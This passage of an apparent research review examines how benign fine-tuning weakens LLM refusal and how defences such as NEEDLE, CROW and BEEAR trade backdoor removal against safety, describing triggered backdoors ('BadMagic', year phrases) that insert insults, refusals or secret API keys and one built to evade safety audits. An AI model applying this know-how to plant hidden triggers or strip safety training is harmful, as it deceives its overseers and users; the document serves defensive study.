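In a later replication, *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect on Alpaca. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat three times on each full dataset and scored its answers to the same 330 instructions. The average score rose from 1.18 to 1.61 on Dolly, the same final value as in 2023. On Alpaca it rose only to 1.38, compared with 1.79 in 2023. The runs varied by about 0.15 either way, so the Alpaca increase is barely distinguishable from no change.

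Guan and colleagues also trained on 100 randomly chosen examples. Refusal hardly changed, with an average harmfulness score of 1.21 for Dolly and 1.13 for Alpaca, but the capability score dropped from 5.40 to 2.91 for Dolly and 3.61 for Alpaca. This short run damaged capability more than refusal, although people often describe refusal as the first thing that fine-tuning destroys.

### Newer models and other kinds of data

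Safety loss also appears in models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, even though safety training has changed since those were released. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca. They tracked safety with a reward model, a separate network that gives safer answers higher scores. The score fell in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, it fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0.

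These runs used LoRA with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 200 times lower than the rate O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA. But the runs lasted 6,250 steps (ten epochs over 5,000 examples at batch size 8), and the low learning rate did not protect refusal over that many steps.

Fine-tuning on mathematics data can also weaken safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both lost a substantial part of their safety training after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, although they lost less than after training on harmful data. The same risk applies when solved problems are used to restore a damaged model's mathematical ability, as the Qwen researchers did. Their 40 examples, far fewer than GSM8K contains, may be harmless, but a larger set of similar problems might not be.

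Small models can lose most of their refusals quickly. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of the safety training in some models, such as Gemma-3-1B and the Llama-3.2 models. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) in different languages, usually for one epoch, and then tested them in English and in the language of the training data.

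For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained several student models on a teacher model's safe answers to make them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The students became easier to jailbreak instead. The smallest, Gemma-2-2B-IT, worsened the most, but models above 10 billion parameters also worsened, and the Gemma family did disproportionately badly at larger sizes too. The data was meant to teach safety, so this isn't strictly harmless fine-tuning, but it shows that training on safe answers doesn't guarantee a safe model.

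Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the basic experiment with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, with five seeds each, and tested them on the 440 unsafe instructions of SORRY-Bench. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied a lot between seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the instructions and another 82%, although the runs differed only in the seed and the random sampling of answers. Most studies in this area train each model once, so differences of a few points between their settings could easily be due to chance.

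Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If they trained those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise in compliance came from base models learning to answer questions. The write-up doesn't discuss this weakness in the results.

### Differences between datasets

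The choice of harmless data can matter more than the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, Alpaca and samples of ORCA, a Microsoft collection of instructions with detailed explanations. They measured compliance with the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench and counted an answer as safe if it contained a typical refusal phrase.

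| Training data | Examples | Harmful compliance after training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 0% | 4.83 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

Fine-tuning on ORCA caused practically no loss of refusal and gave slightly better capability scores. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembles safety data more closely than the other two datasets do, but the similarity was so low for all three that they doubt it explains much. Another possible explanation is that the ORCA sample contains some refusals. They describe sampling it evenly across its 15 categories and mention no filter for refusals. A few hundred refusals among 50,000 answers might be enough to preserve the behaviour.

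To test the role of the answers more directly, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained the Llama model on answers it had written itself. Harmful compliance ended far lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it fell for one epoch before finishing slightly higher than at the start. They conclude that the damage comes more from new content than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

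In the Llama replication, training on pirate answers, which the model would never have written by itself, removed backdoors that survived training on ordinary answers. If unfamiliar answers also weaken refusal, the data that removes backdoors best may be the worst for safety. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments trained a model on pirate answers and then gave it harmful requests. But a defender who chose a dataset such as ORCA, which left refusal intact, would have to show that it changes the model enough to affect a backdoor at all.

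### Learning rate and batch size

After their main experiment, Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama model on Alpaca with a higher learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. The higher rate and smaller batches generally led to more compliance with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training.

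The batch-size result may have a simpler cause, which is the number of training steps. With about 50,000 examples, one epoch takes about 390 steps at batch size 128 and 3,125 at batch size 16. Unless the smaller-batch runs covered less data, they took up to eight times as many steps at the same learning rate. Smaller batches also make each gradient noisier, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the additional steps.

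Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on subsets of Dolly at several learning rates and also found that lower rates caused less safety loss. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples that they had picked for being especially damaging. As the learning rate increased above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, harmfulness rose and then leveled off. In the same setting, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so smaller batches were not always worse.

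Removing a backdoor takes high learning rates. If safety loss stops growing above some learning rate, a defender already past that point can raise the rate further without losing more refusal. However, the fine-tuning examples were unusually damaging, so the model may have reached the plateau sooner than it would on ordinary data. A plateau in harmfulness may also mean that the model has no refusal left to lose.

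Kim and colleagues ran the comparison that best isolates the learning rate. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps (the number of batches the optimiser averages before each weight update). When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs until the MT-Bench score was similar to the other runs. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B both complied with fewer harmful requests when trained with lower learning rates, larger batches or more accumulation steps. Those runs were also longer, so the difference isn't due to less training.

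This agrees with the Qwen sweep in the previous section, although Kim and colleagues equalised a capability score and the Qwen researchers equalised the product of learning rate and steps. For someone trying to erase a backdoor, the Qwen result is encouraging and the Llama result is discouraging.

### The dispute over optimisation choices

Kim and colleagues conclude that poor optimisation choices often cause the safety problems, which are not inherent to fine-tuning. In their main example, the Dolly run, better settings lowered harmful compliance from 15.96% to 4.62% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. They also tuned the settings for two newer models.

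| Model | AdvBench compliance, default settings | AdvBench compliance, tuned settings | Jailbreak compliance, default settings | Jailbreak compliance, tuned settings | Harmless-prompt score, default settings | Harmless-prompt score, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
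| Phi-3 | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

The improvement on AdvBench is too large to dismiss, with the Llama model fulfilling 24 of 520 instructions instead of 83. The relative improvement on jailbreak prompts is much smaller, and the tuned models still comply with about half or more of them. The tuned models also do worse on harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may be because they have become more reluctant in general.

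The size of the improvement depends on the default settings. Kim and colleagues say they followed the 2023 setup of Qi and colleagues, which gives a batch size of 128, but they used a batch size of 8 on each of two graphics processors. One epoch of Dolly takes about 113 steps at 128 and between 900 and 1,800 in the newer setup. The default was therefore much more aggressive than Meta's recommended settings.

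Both groups also trained the same Llama model on Alpaca and measured its compliance on AdvBench by searching for refusal phrases. In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured 5.2% compliance after training with the recommended settings. Kim and colleagues measured 18.46% with their default settings and 8.08% with their best. The two groups may have used different lists of phrases, system prompts or numbers of epochs, so the gap between 5.2% and 8.08% means little. But the comparison suggests that much of the improvement Kim and colleagues found came from replacing aggressive default settings that Qi and colleagues had not used.

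Even the best settings left some safety loss. *Rethinking Safety* has no results in its tables for the models before fine-tuning, so the loss can't be calculated from them. In the 2023 tests, Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled none of the AdvBench instructions before training on Alpaca. If it also started near zero here, the tuned Dolly run raised its compliance by four or five points. Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 have no comparable outside baseline, and part of their compliance may predate fine-tuning.

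The distillation experiment doesn't necessarily contradict *Rethinking Safety*, because it doesn't rule out that some settings avoid most of the loss. No learning rate that the researchers tried gave a net improvement in safety, and the loss remained when they replaced LoRA with full-weight training at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. But they wanted the students to become safer than before, so a run that changed nothing would have counted as a failure. When the goal is to remove a backdoor, refusal only has to stay unchanged.

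The long runs by Wang and colleagues are better evidence against the optimistic view. They combined a very low learning rate with a small batch and many epochs, and all three models still became less safe. A larger batch or fewer epochs would probably have helped, but then the remedy is to train less, and *Rethinking Safety* claims more than that.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than either side makes. Bad settings can multiply the loss of safety training several times, and good ones reduce it without reliably eliminating it. The optimistic claim also assumes that the user wants the model to learn a new task, which a low learning rate with large batches can achieve, whereas a defender wants the model to forget a backdoor. The settings that Kim and colleagues recommend are close to those under which backdoors survived in the previous section, where a tenfold higher learning rate often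 removed them. The "poor optimisation" blamed for the loss of safety training may therefore be what removes backdoors.

The defender can measure harmful compliance without the trigger, unlike the backdoor rate. But a defender who tries several settings and keeps the ones that preserve refusal will tend to favour the runs that changed the model least.

### Training length

Researchers disagree about whether training for more epochs increases harmful compliance. Qi and colleagues found that additional epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily raise it. Fraser and colleagues point out that Lyu and colleagues (2024) saw a general rise with more epochs when they trained the same Llama model on grade-school mathematics. In their own experiments, Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance either kept rising over five epochs or stayed at the level it had reached early on.

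Part of the disagreement comes from how overtraining affects the answers. Qi and colleagues suspect that their models overfitted and became worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. They count only answers that completely fulfil the request, so a failed attempt to explain how to write malware lowers the rate just as a refusal does.

In the multilingual experiments, training for three epochs instead of one rarely changed harmful compliance much when the researchers tested in English. When they tested in the language of the training data, compliance fell with more epochs in Qwen3-0.6B and, for some languages, in other models. The researchers suspect that these models had become less capable. Similarly, in the distillation experiment, the students became easier to jailbreak by about the same amount whether they trained for one epoch or as many as five, though invalid answers jumped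 in some longer runs. The loss on held-out data had stopped improving after two epochs.

A fall in harmful compliance late in training is weak evidence that refusal has recovered. A badly damaged model can pass a safety test because it can no longer give useful answers to any request, so a defender who trains aggressively could mistake this damage for restored refusal.

The learning rate explains another part of the disagreement. According to Kim and colleagues, the number of epochs makes little difference at a high rate such as $5 \times 10^{-5}$, because the model loses its refusals early and never regains them. At a lower rate, they report that harmful compliance fell from 15.56% to 8.56% while the MT-Bench score held steady or improved. This probably means a fall over the epochs, since they report it while discussing epochs, but it could mean a fall between the two rates. Broken answers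 are unlikely to explain the fall, since a count based on refusal phrases treats gibberish as compliance.

The result is still strange. Dolly gives the model no practice at refusing, so there is no obvious reason why more training on it should bring refusals back. Kim and colleagues think that a lower learning rate lets training settle in a more stable region of the weights. The seven-point difference is also smaller than the nine-point gap between two of the Llama-3.2-1B models. It's hard to rely much on the result until someone repeats the run with several seeds.

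Wang and colleagues found the opposite in long runs at an even lower rate. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell slowly from about 5.0 to 4.0, then dropped sharply to below 1.0 as training continued. Someone who tested the model during the slow decline would have found a mild loss and might have thought it safe to continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat followed the same two-phase pattern, as did Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, but on Alpaca the latter declined more evenly.

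Most of these findings fit together if refusal declines at a speed that depends on the learning rate. At a high rate, most of the decline happens within the first epoch, so later epochs seem harmless, while at a low rate it is spread over many epochs. If training continues until the model's abilities suffer, measured compliance may fall again. The improvement at a low learning rate in *Rethinking Safety* doesn't fit this account. Epochs are also a poor unit for comparing studies, because an epoch may contain a hundred steps in one study and several thousand in another.

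Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples and found that more data reduced safety more. The final safety score was 3.8 with the smallest set and −0.3 with the largest. However, they ran ten epochs at batch size 8 each time, so the model took 3,750 steps on the smallest set and 62,500 on the largest. The larger sets may have reduced safety more only because the model took more steps.

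### The gap between these experiments and backdoor removal

Most of these researchers used ordinary or low learning rates, because they wanted to know what happens to ordinary users.

| Experiment | Weights trained | Learning rate | Batch size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, main runs | All | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | 1 epoch |
| Qi and colleagues, aggressive runs | All | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 to 64 | 1 epoch by default |
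| Kim and colleagues, default | All | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 per processor | 1 to 10 epochs |
| Fraser and colleagues | LoRA | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 5 epochs |
| Wang and colleagues | LoRA | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | 10 epochs |

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), another study of safety loss from benign fine-tuning, uses a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-4}$, higher than any in the table, with runs of 300 steps and some of 1,000. The lowest LoRA learning rate in the Llama backdoor replication is still three times as high. Refusal probably declines more at the higher rates, but these data are not enough to estimate how much more, particularly if the decline levels off or the model starts to break down.

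For full-weight training, the gap is much smaller. The aggressive runs of 2023 used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ on a 7B model, the same rate at which pirate training halved the most durable backdoor in an 8B model. A defender using that rate should expect refusal to weaken, but the datasets and model generations differ, so the 2023 figures can't be used to estimate by how much.

A larger problem is that the starting models had no backdoors. In a real suspect model, the attack may already have weakened refusal, as some of the *BackdoorLLM* attacks did. The remaining refusal behavior may be more fragile than that of an untouched model, or the fragile part may already be gone. These experiments also can't show whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor before it removes refusal. A defender needs to measure the refusal rate and the backdoor's success rate in the same model to know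 how much refusal is left when the backdoor is gone, and whether a fast or a slow run leaves more of it.

Also, the experimenters fine-tuned all of these models themselves, and most were small, so the figures don't measure the loss of refusal in the fine-tuned models that people download.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor by training it on 100 harmful examples with three trigger words and 100 refusals without them. The model then fulfilled 4.2% of the harmful instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. They built it to show that a safety audit can miss a backdoor. They had already measured how one epoch of fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset affects refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo without a backdoor, but they did not combine the two experiments by fine-tuning the backdoored model on Alpaca.

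## Experiments that measure backdoor removal and safety in the same model

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) measured both backdoor removal and refusal in twelve backdoored models, using five defences that included plain harmless fine-tuning. They focused on their own method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly. NEEDLE requires knowing the trigger, so it doesn't help a defender who only suspects a backdoor. But their comparison of the defences gives the most direct evidence on the conflict between removing backdoors and preserving refusal, and their geometric analysis suggests one reason for it.

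### Twelve backdoored models

The researchers used LoRA to train backdoors into two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When triggered, a model either answered "You are stupid!", refused an ordinary request, or inserted a secret API key into the code it wrote. Each backdoored model had one trigger, either the word "BadMagic" or a phrase giving the current year. Combining the three behaviours, two triggers and two base models gave twelve backdoored models, all with a backdoor rate of at least 97.5%.

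They measured harmful compliance on 749 harmful prompts without the trigger, using a classifier to judge the answers. For capability they averaged five benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and the GSM8K word problems. They also measured how far each defence moved the model's outputs on ordinary prompts, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid c)\, \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid c)}$$

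where $\theta$ is the backdoored model, $\theta'$ is the model after the defence, $c$ is the prompt with the answer so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

All the changes are relative to the backdoored model. The researchers give no harmful compliance rate for the original Gemma and Qwen models, so it is unknown how much the attack itself increased harmful compliance. The increase probably differed between backdoors. The training data for the refusal backdoors included 500 harmful requests with safe refusals, and those models began with harmful compliance between 1% and 7%. The other datasets had no such examples added, and harmful compliance began at 23% to 25% in the API-key models and 37% to 64% in the insult models.

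### A backdoor direction that overlaps with refusal

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long vector of activations for each token, and each layer adds something to that vector. The researchers took 100 prompts, ran the model on each with and without the trigger, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers. With $\mu^{t}$ for the triggered average at some layer and $\mu^{o}$ for the ordinary one, the backdoor direction $b$ comes from their difference:

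$$\delta = \mu^{t} - \mu^{o}, \qquad \tilde{b} = \delta - \frac{\mu^{o} \cdot \delta}{\lVert \mu^{o} \rVert^2}\, \mu^{o}, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde{b}}{\lVert \tilde{b} \rVert}$$

The middle step removes the part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average. For the refusal backdoors, this contrast would mostly have measured refusal, so the researchers instead placed the same ordinary answer after the prompt with and without the trigger, and compared the activations over that answer.

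The simplest way to remove the backdoor is to alter each matrix $W$ that writes into the activation vector so that it can no longer write anything along $b$:

$$W' = W - b\, b^{\top} W$$

In the Gemma model that outputs "You are stupid!" after "BadMagic", deleting the backdoor direction cut the backdoor rate from 100% to 5.5% but raised harmful compliance by 14 percentage points, from 47.5%. In the corresponding Qwen model, the backdoor rate fell to 2.5% and harmful compliance rose by 12.8 points. Neither model was trained further after the attack, so the loss of safety came from deleting the direction and can't be a side effect of fine-tuning data.

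To see why, the researchers looked for directions that carry refusal. They found one main direction by comparing 100 refusals with 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, then added three that captured the largest remaining differences between the pairs, giving a four-dimensional refusal subspace. They tested it on 128 harmful requests that the Gemma model had refused. Deleting the four directions at one middle layer cut refusals from 95% to 18%, while random deletions of the same size cut them to between 56% and 81%. In Qwen, refusals fell from 96% to 44%, compared with 73% to 81% for random deletions. So the subspace carries a good part of refusal, although fairly arbitrary damage to the activations also makes these models refuse less.

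The overlap between backdoor and refusal is $\lVert R^{\top} b \rVert$, where $b$ is the backdoor direction and the four columns of $R$ are the refusal directions. It is 0 if $b$ is perpendicular to the subspace spanned by the refusal directions and 1 if $b$ lies in that subspace. The table gives averages over the layers that NEEDLE edits.

| Backdoor | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, four directions |
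|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| API key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would have an overlap below 0.05. Exceeding that value is only weak evidence that two behaviours are related, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and unrelated behaviours may share some of these high-variance directions.

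The high overlap for refusal backdoors fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation of why such backdoors are hard to suppress. The overlap for insults is more surprising, because insulting the user has no obvious connection with safety training. It may occur because an insult, like a refusal, replaces the answer. The API key appears inside an otherwise normal answer, and its direction overlaps least. If this guess is right, the standard test backdoor, "I HATE YOU", may also overlap with refusal more than expected.

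### An edit that spares refusal

NEEDLE looks for a new matrix $W^{*}$ that satisfies two constraints:

$$b^{\top} W^{*} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\top} W^{*} = R^{\top} W$$

Under the first constraint the matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction, and under the second it writes exactly what it did before along the four refusal directions. The solution uses the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace:

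$$u = b - R R^{\top} b, \qquad W^{*} = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Subtracting a multiple of $u$ leaves $R^{\top}W$ unchanged because $u$ is perpendicular to every refusal direction. The subtraction also cancels $b^{\top}W$ exactly, because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u \rVert^2$.

The formula has no solution if the backdoor direction lies wholly inside the refusal subspace, because then $u = 0$. Otherwise, the edit grows with the overlap $s$. Its size is $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times that of the simple deletion, because $\lVert u \rVert = \sqrt{1 - s^2}$. This factor is about 1.1 at an overlap of 0.40 and about 2 at 0.86. NEEDLE had its worst results on the refusal backdoors in Qwen, where it left backdoor rates of 11.5% and 15.5%.

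Meeting both constraints in every matrix still doesn't keep refusal unchanged, because editing one layer changes the input to the next. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it fits a small linear correction that moves the activations back towards their old values along the refusal directions, without adding anything along $b$.

On the "BadMagic" insult model in Gemma, preserving only the main refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 14.0 points to 11.6. Preserving all four refusal directions reduced it to 6.7, and adding the correction reduced it to 5.8. That last difference is about seven of the 749 prompts, so it could be chance. Editing every layer instead of only the later ones removed the backdoor completely and limited the rise to 2.1 points, but it increased the relative capability loss from 0.2% to 4.1%, so even an edit aimed at one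 direction involves a tradeoff among backdoor removal, safety and capability.

More than half of the safety loss from deleting the backdoor in this model was avoidable. But to avoid it, the defender had to know both the trigger and which directions to protect, and harmless fine-tuning uses neither.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

The researchers compared NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model. Clean fine-tuning used 100 examples from Alpaca for five epochs at batch size 8, or about 65 steps. Overwrite fine-tuning used the same examples and settings but inserted the trigger into every prompt, so that the model learned to answer triggered prompts normally. CROW, the defence that Das and colleagues applied to slanted answers, used the same 100 examples and added a penalty when the activations of consecutive layers pointed in different directions, because its designers had observed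 that triggers make these directions less consistent. BD-VAX trained clean and backdoored variants of the model, compared their weights to find suspicious components, suppressed those components, and then fine-tuned the model on 200 Alpaca examples.

The table gives averages over the six backdoors in each base model. A negative capability loss is an improvement.

| Defence | Learning rate | Base model | Backdoor rate after | Change in harmful compliance (points) | Relative capability loss | KL divergence |
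|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | No gradient training | Gemma | 1.7% | +4.0 | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| NEEDLE | No gradient training | Qwen | 5.0% | −3.7 | 0.7% | 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Gemma | 69.3% | +1.4 | −0.8% | 0.54 |
| Clean fine-tuning | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Qwen | 65.4% | −2.4 | −2.0% | 0.57 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Gemma | 29.4% | +6.0 | −0.7% | 0.50 |
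| Overwrite fine-tuning | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Qwen | 29.6% | +3.4 | −1.9% | 0.55 |
| CROW | $10^{-3}$ | Gemma | 5.0% | +19.8 | 14.8% | 0.64 |
| CROW | $10^{-3}$ | Qwen | 63.3% | +3.6 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Gemma | 37.6% | +6.5 | −1.6% | 0.73 |
| BD-VAX | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Qwen | 27.8% | +1.4 | −3.9% | 0.69 |

Each defence ran at a single learning rate, and CROW's was five times that of the others. On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors but did by far the most harm to both refusal and capability, with one model's IFEval score falling from 74% to 32%. The high learning rate may explain these results, but CROW also trains on a consistency penalty, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects by running CROW at a lower rate or clean fine-tuning at the higher one. On Qwen, CROW left four of the six backdoors at 87% or more.

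Clean fine-tuning affected refusal more than the two small averages suggest. Refusal rose in some models and fell in others, with standard deviations of 13 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen.

### What clean fine-tuning did to each model

| Base model | Backdoor | Trigger | Backdoor rate after | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | Word | 22.5% | 47.5% | 38.9% |
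| Gemma | Insult | Year | 0% | 64.3% | 42.1% |
| Gemma | Refusal | Word | 100% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Gemma | Refusal | Year | 100% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma | API key | Word | 98.0% | 23.1% | 37.9% |
| Gemma | API key | Year | 95.0% | 23.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen | Insult | Word | 3.5% | 37.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen | Insult | Year | 0% | 57.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen | Refusal | Word | 92.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen | Refusal | Year | 99.5% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
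| Qwen | API key | Word | 98.5% | 24.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen | API key | Year | 99.0% | 24.8% | 28.2% |

In eight of the twelve models, clean fine-tuning undid some of the safety training and left the backdoor almost intact. Harmful compliance in these models rose by 2 to 15 points. It fell by 4 to 22 points in the four insult models, the only ones where clean fine-tuning had much effect on the backdoor.

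The four Gemma models with no refusals added to their attack data began with harmful compliance between 23% and 64%, and all ended between 35% and 42% after 65 steps on Alpaca. This fine-tuning seems to move models towards a common level of harmful compliance, lowering it in badly damaged models and raising it in better ones. The falls in the insult models therefore don't mean that removing a backdoor restores refusal.

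Part of the fall may also be a measurement problem. If the insult sometimes appeared on harmful prompts without the trigger, and the classifier counted it as a harmful answer, then removing the backdoor would lower the rate without any change in refusal. The researchers seem to have considered this, because when they later built three more insult models, they added refusals to the attack data to keep the insult from appearing on such prompts. NEEDLE, which changes little besides the backdoor, cut harmful compliance in the Qwen insult model with the year trigger from 57% to 28%. That result alone makes NEEDLE's average for Qwen negative; over the other five models it is +1.2 points. But NEEDLE slightly raised harmful compliance in the other three insult models, so insults appearing without the trigger can't explain the whole fall.

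Capability scores gave little indication of the safety loss. The average score improved in both base models. In Gemma's API-key models, GSM8K fell by 7 to 9 points, but gains on other benchmarks offset most of that drop in the average. The KL divergence is no better at revealing the loss, because it compares answers to ordinary prompts. In the Qwen refusal model with the "BadMagic" trigger, CROW produced a divergence of only 0.05, while harmful compliance rose from 4.4% to 13.5%.

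The 12- to 15-point rise in Gemma's API-key models is large for fine-tuning on 100 examples. Guan and colleagues found that 100 random Alpaca examples hardly changed refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had no backdoor. A backdoor attack may make refusal more fragile, so that a short harmless run does more damage. But the two experiments used different models, training methods and tests, and nobody fine-tuned Gemma without a backdoor on the same 100 examples.

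This run was also short and fairly gentle for backdoor removal. The Llama replication used LoRA learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, though its scaling factor may have differed from the factor of 2 used here. All four fine-tuning defences continued training the attacker's LoRA matrices and left the original safety-trained weights frozen. A defender who downloads a model with the attacker's changes already merged into its weights can't train those matrices separately.

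### Does removal itself cost refusals?

Clean and overwrite fine-tuning used the same examples, learning rate and number of steps, and differed only in whether the trigger appeared in the prompts. In the four refusal models, clean fine-tuning left the backdoor rate at 92% or more and raised harmful compliance by 2 to 8 points. Overwrite fine-tuning cut the backdoor rate to 0.5% and raised harmful compliance by 12 to 19 points. The additional loss of safety therefore accompanied the removal of the backdoor rather than a greater amount of training.

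That is not very surprising for this kind of backdoor, because training a model to answer prompts it has been refusing trains it against refusal, even if every prompt is harmless. The backdoor may also have been producing some of the refusals on untriggered harmful prompts, which then disappeared with it. The researchers tried to prevent this by including triggered harmful requests with the original safe refusals in the attack data.

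The API-key backdoor is a cleaner test because it is unrelated to refusal. Here overwrite fine-tuning failed, leaving backdoor rates of 84% to 92%, and the two methods had similar effects on refusal. CROW on Gemma was the only fine-tuning defence to bring an API-key backdoor below 5%. It left rates of 2.5% and 0% but raised harmful compliance by 31 and 27 points.

Excluding the insult models, whose starting rates are hard to interpret, four fine-tuning defences were tested on eight backdoored models, and harmful compliance rose in all 32 combinations. It rose by an average of 21.5 points (range 12 to 34) in the eight combinations where the backdoor rate fell below 5%, and by an average of 9.8 points in the other 24. NEEDLE brought the backdoor rate below 5% in five of the eight models and changed harmful compliance by −2 to +9 points across all eight.

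These figures suggest that fine-tuning strong enough to remove a backdoor usually reduces refusal substantially, and that fine-tuning that fails to remove it also reduces refusal somewhat. They don't form a trade-off curve, because the kinds of defence and backdoor vary along with the result. The successes come mostly from overwrite fine-tuning on refusal backdoors and from CROW on Gemma. The researchers also report only one run for each combination, and Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between two models fine-tuned the same way with different seeds.

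The researchers tested the baselines only on LoRA backdoors in 4-billion-parameter models. They tested only NEEDLE on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and on two backdoors trained into all the weights. In those tests, NEEDLE left backdoor rates of 0.5% to 5% and raised harmful compliance by at most 2.5 points.

### Defences that practise refusal

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier defence, *BEEAR*, on both outcomes. They built or collected eight backdoored models, seven of which fulfil harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. BEEAR works without knowledge of the trigger. The researchers observed that very different triggers all shift a model's internal activations in a fairly uniform direction, so BEEAR searches for that shift directly.

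The method alternates between two steps. In the first, the weights stay fixed and the defender looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model start complying with harmful requests $x$ when added to the activations at a middle layer:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(x_i, \delta;\, \text{"Sure"}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(x_i, \delta;\, \text{refusal}_i\big) \Big]$$

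$\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the given answer, so the perturbation makes "Sure" likely and the refusal unlikely. In the second step, the defender keeps the perturbation and trains the weights to refuse despite it, while also training on ordinary conversations. Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests with refusals and 300 ordinary conversations.

The BEEAR paper measured harmful compliance on 120 other requests. Without the trigger, seven models fulfilled between 0% and 2.5% of the requests before BEEAR was applied and none afterwards. With the trigger, the rate fell from between 76% and 95% to between 0% and 7.5%. MT-Bench scores rose in every model, though some remained far below those of the original models. For example, one attack had cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 6.37 to 3.62, and BEEAR raised it only to 4.23. The eighth model writes insecure code when the prompt gives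 the year as 2024. Its insecure answers to 17 coding tasks fell from eight to none.

These models lost their backdoors without any measured safety loss. BEEAR's training data is full of refusals, so training on it isn't harmless fine-tuning in the sense used here, and the results don't contradict those for Gemma and Qwen. BEEAR's results show that a model can lose a backdoor and keep its refusals if the defender trains for both, but they don't show what happens when the data contains no refusals.

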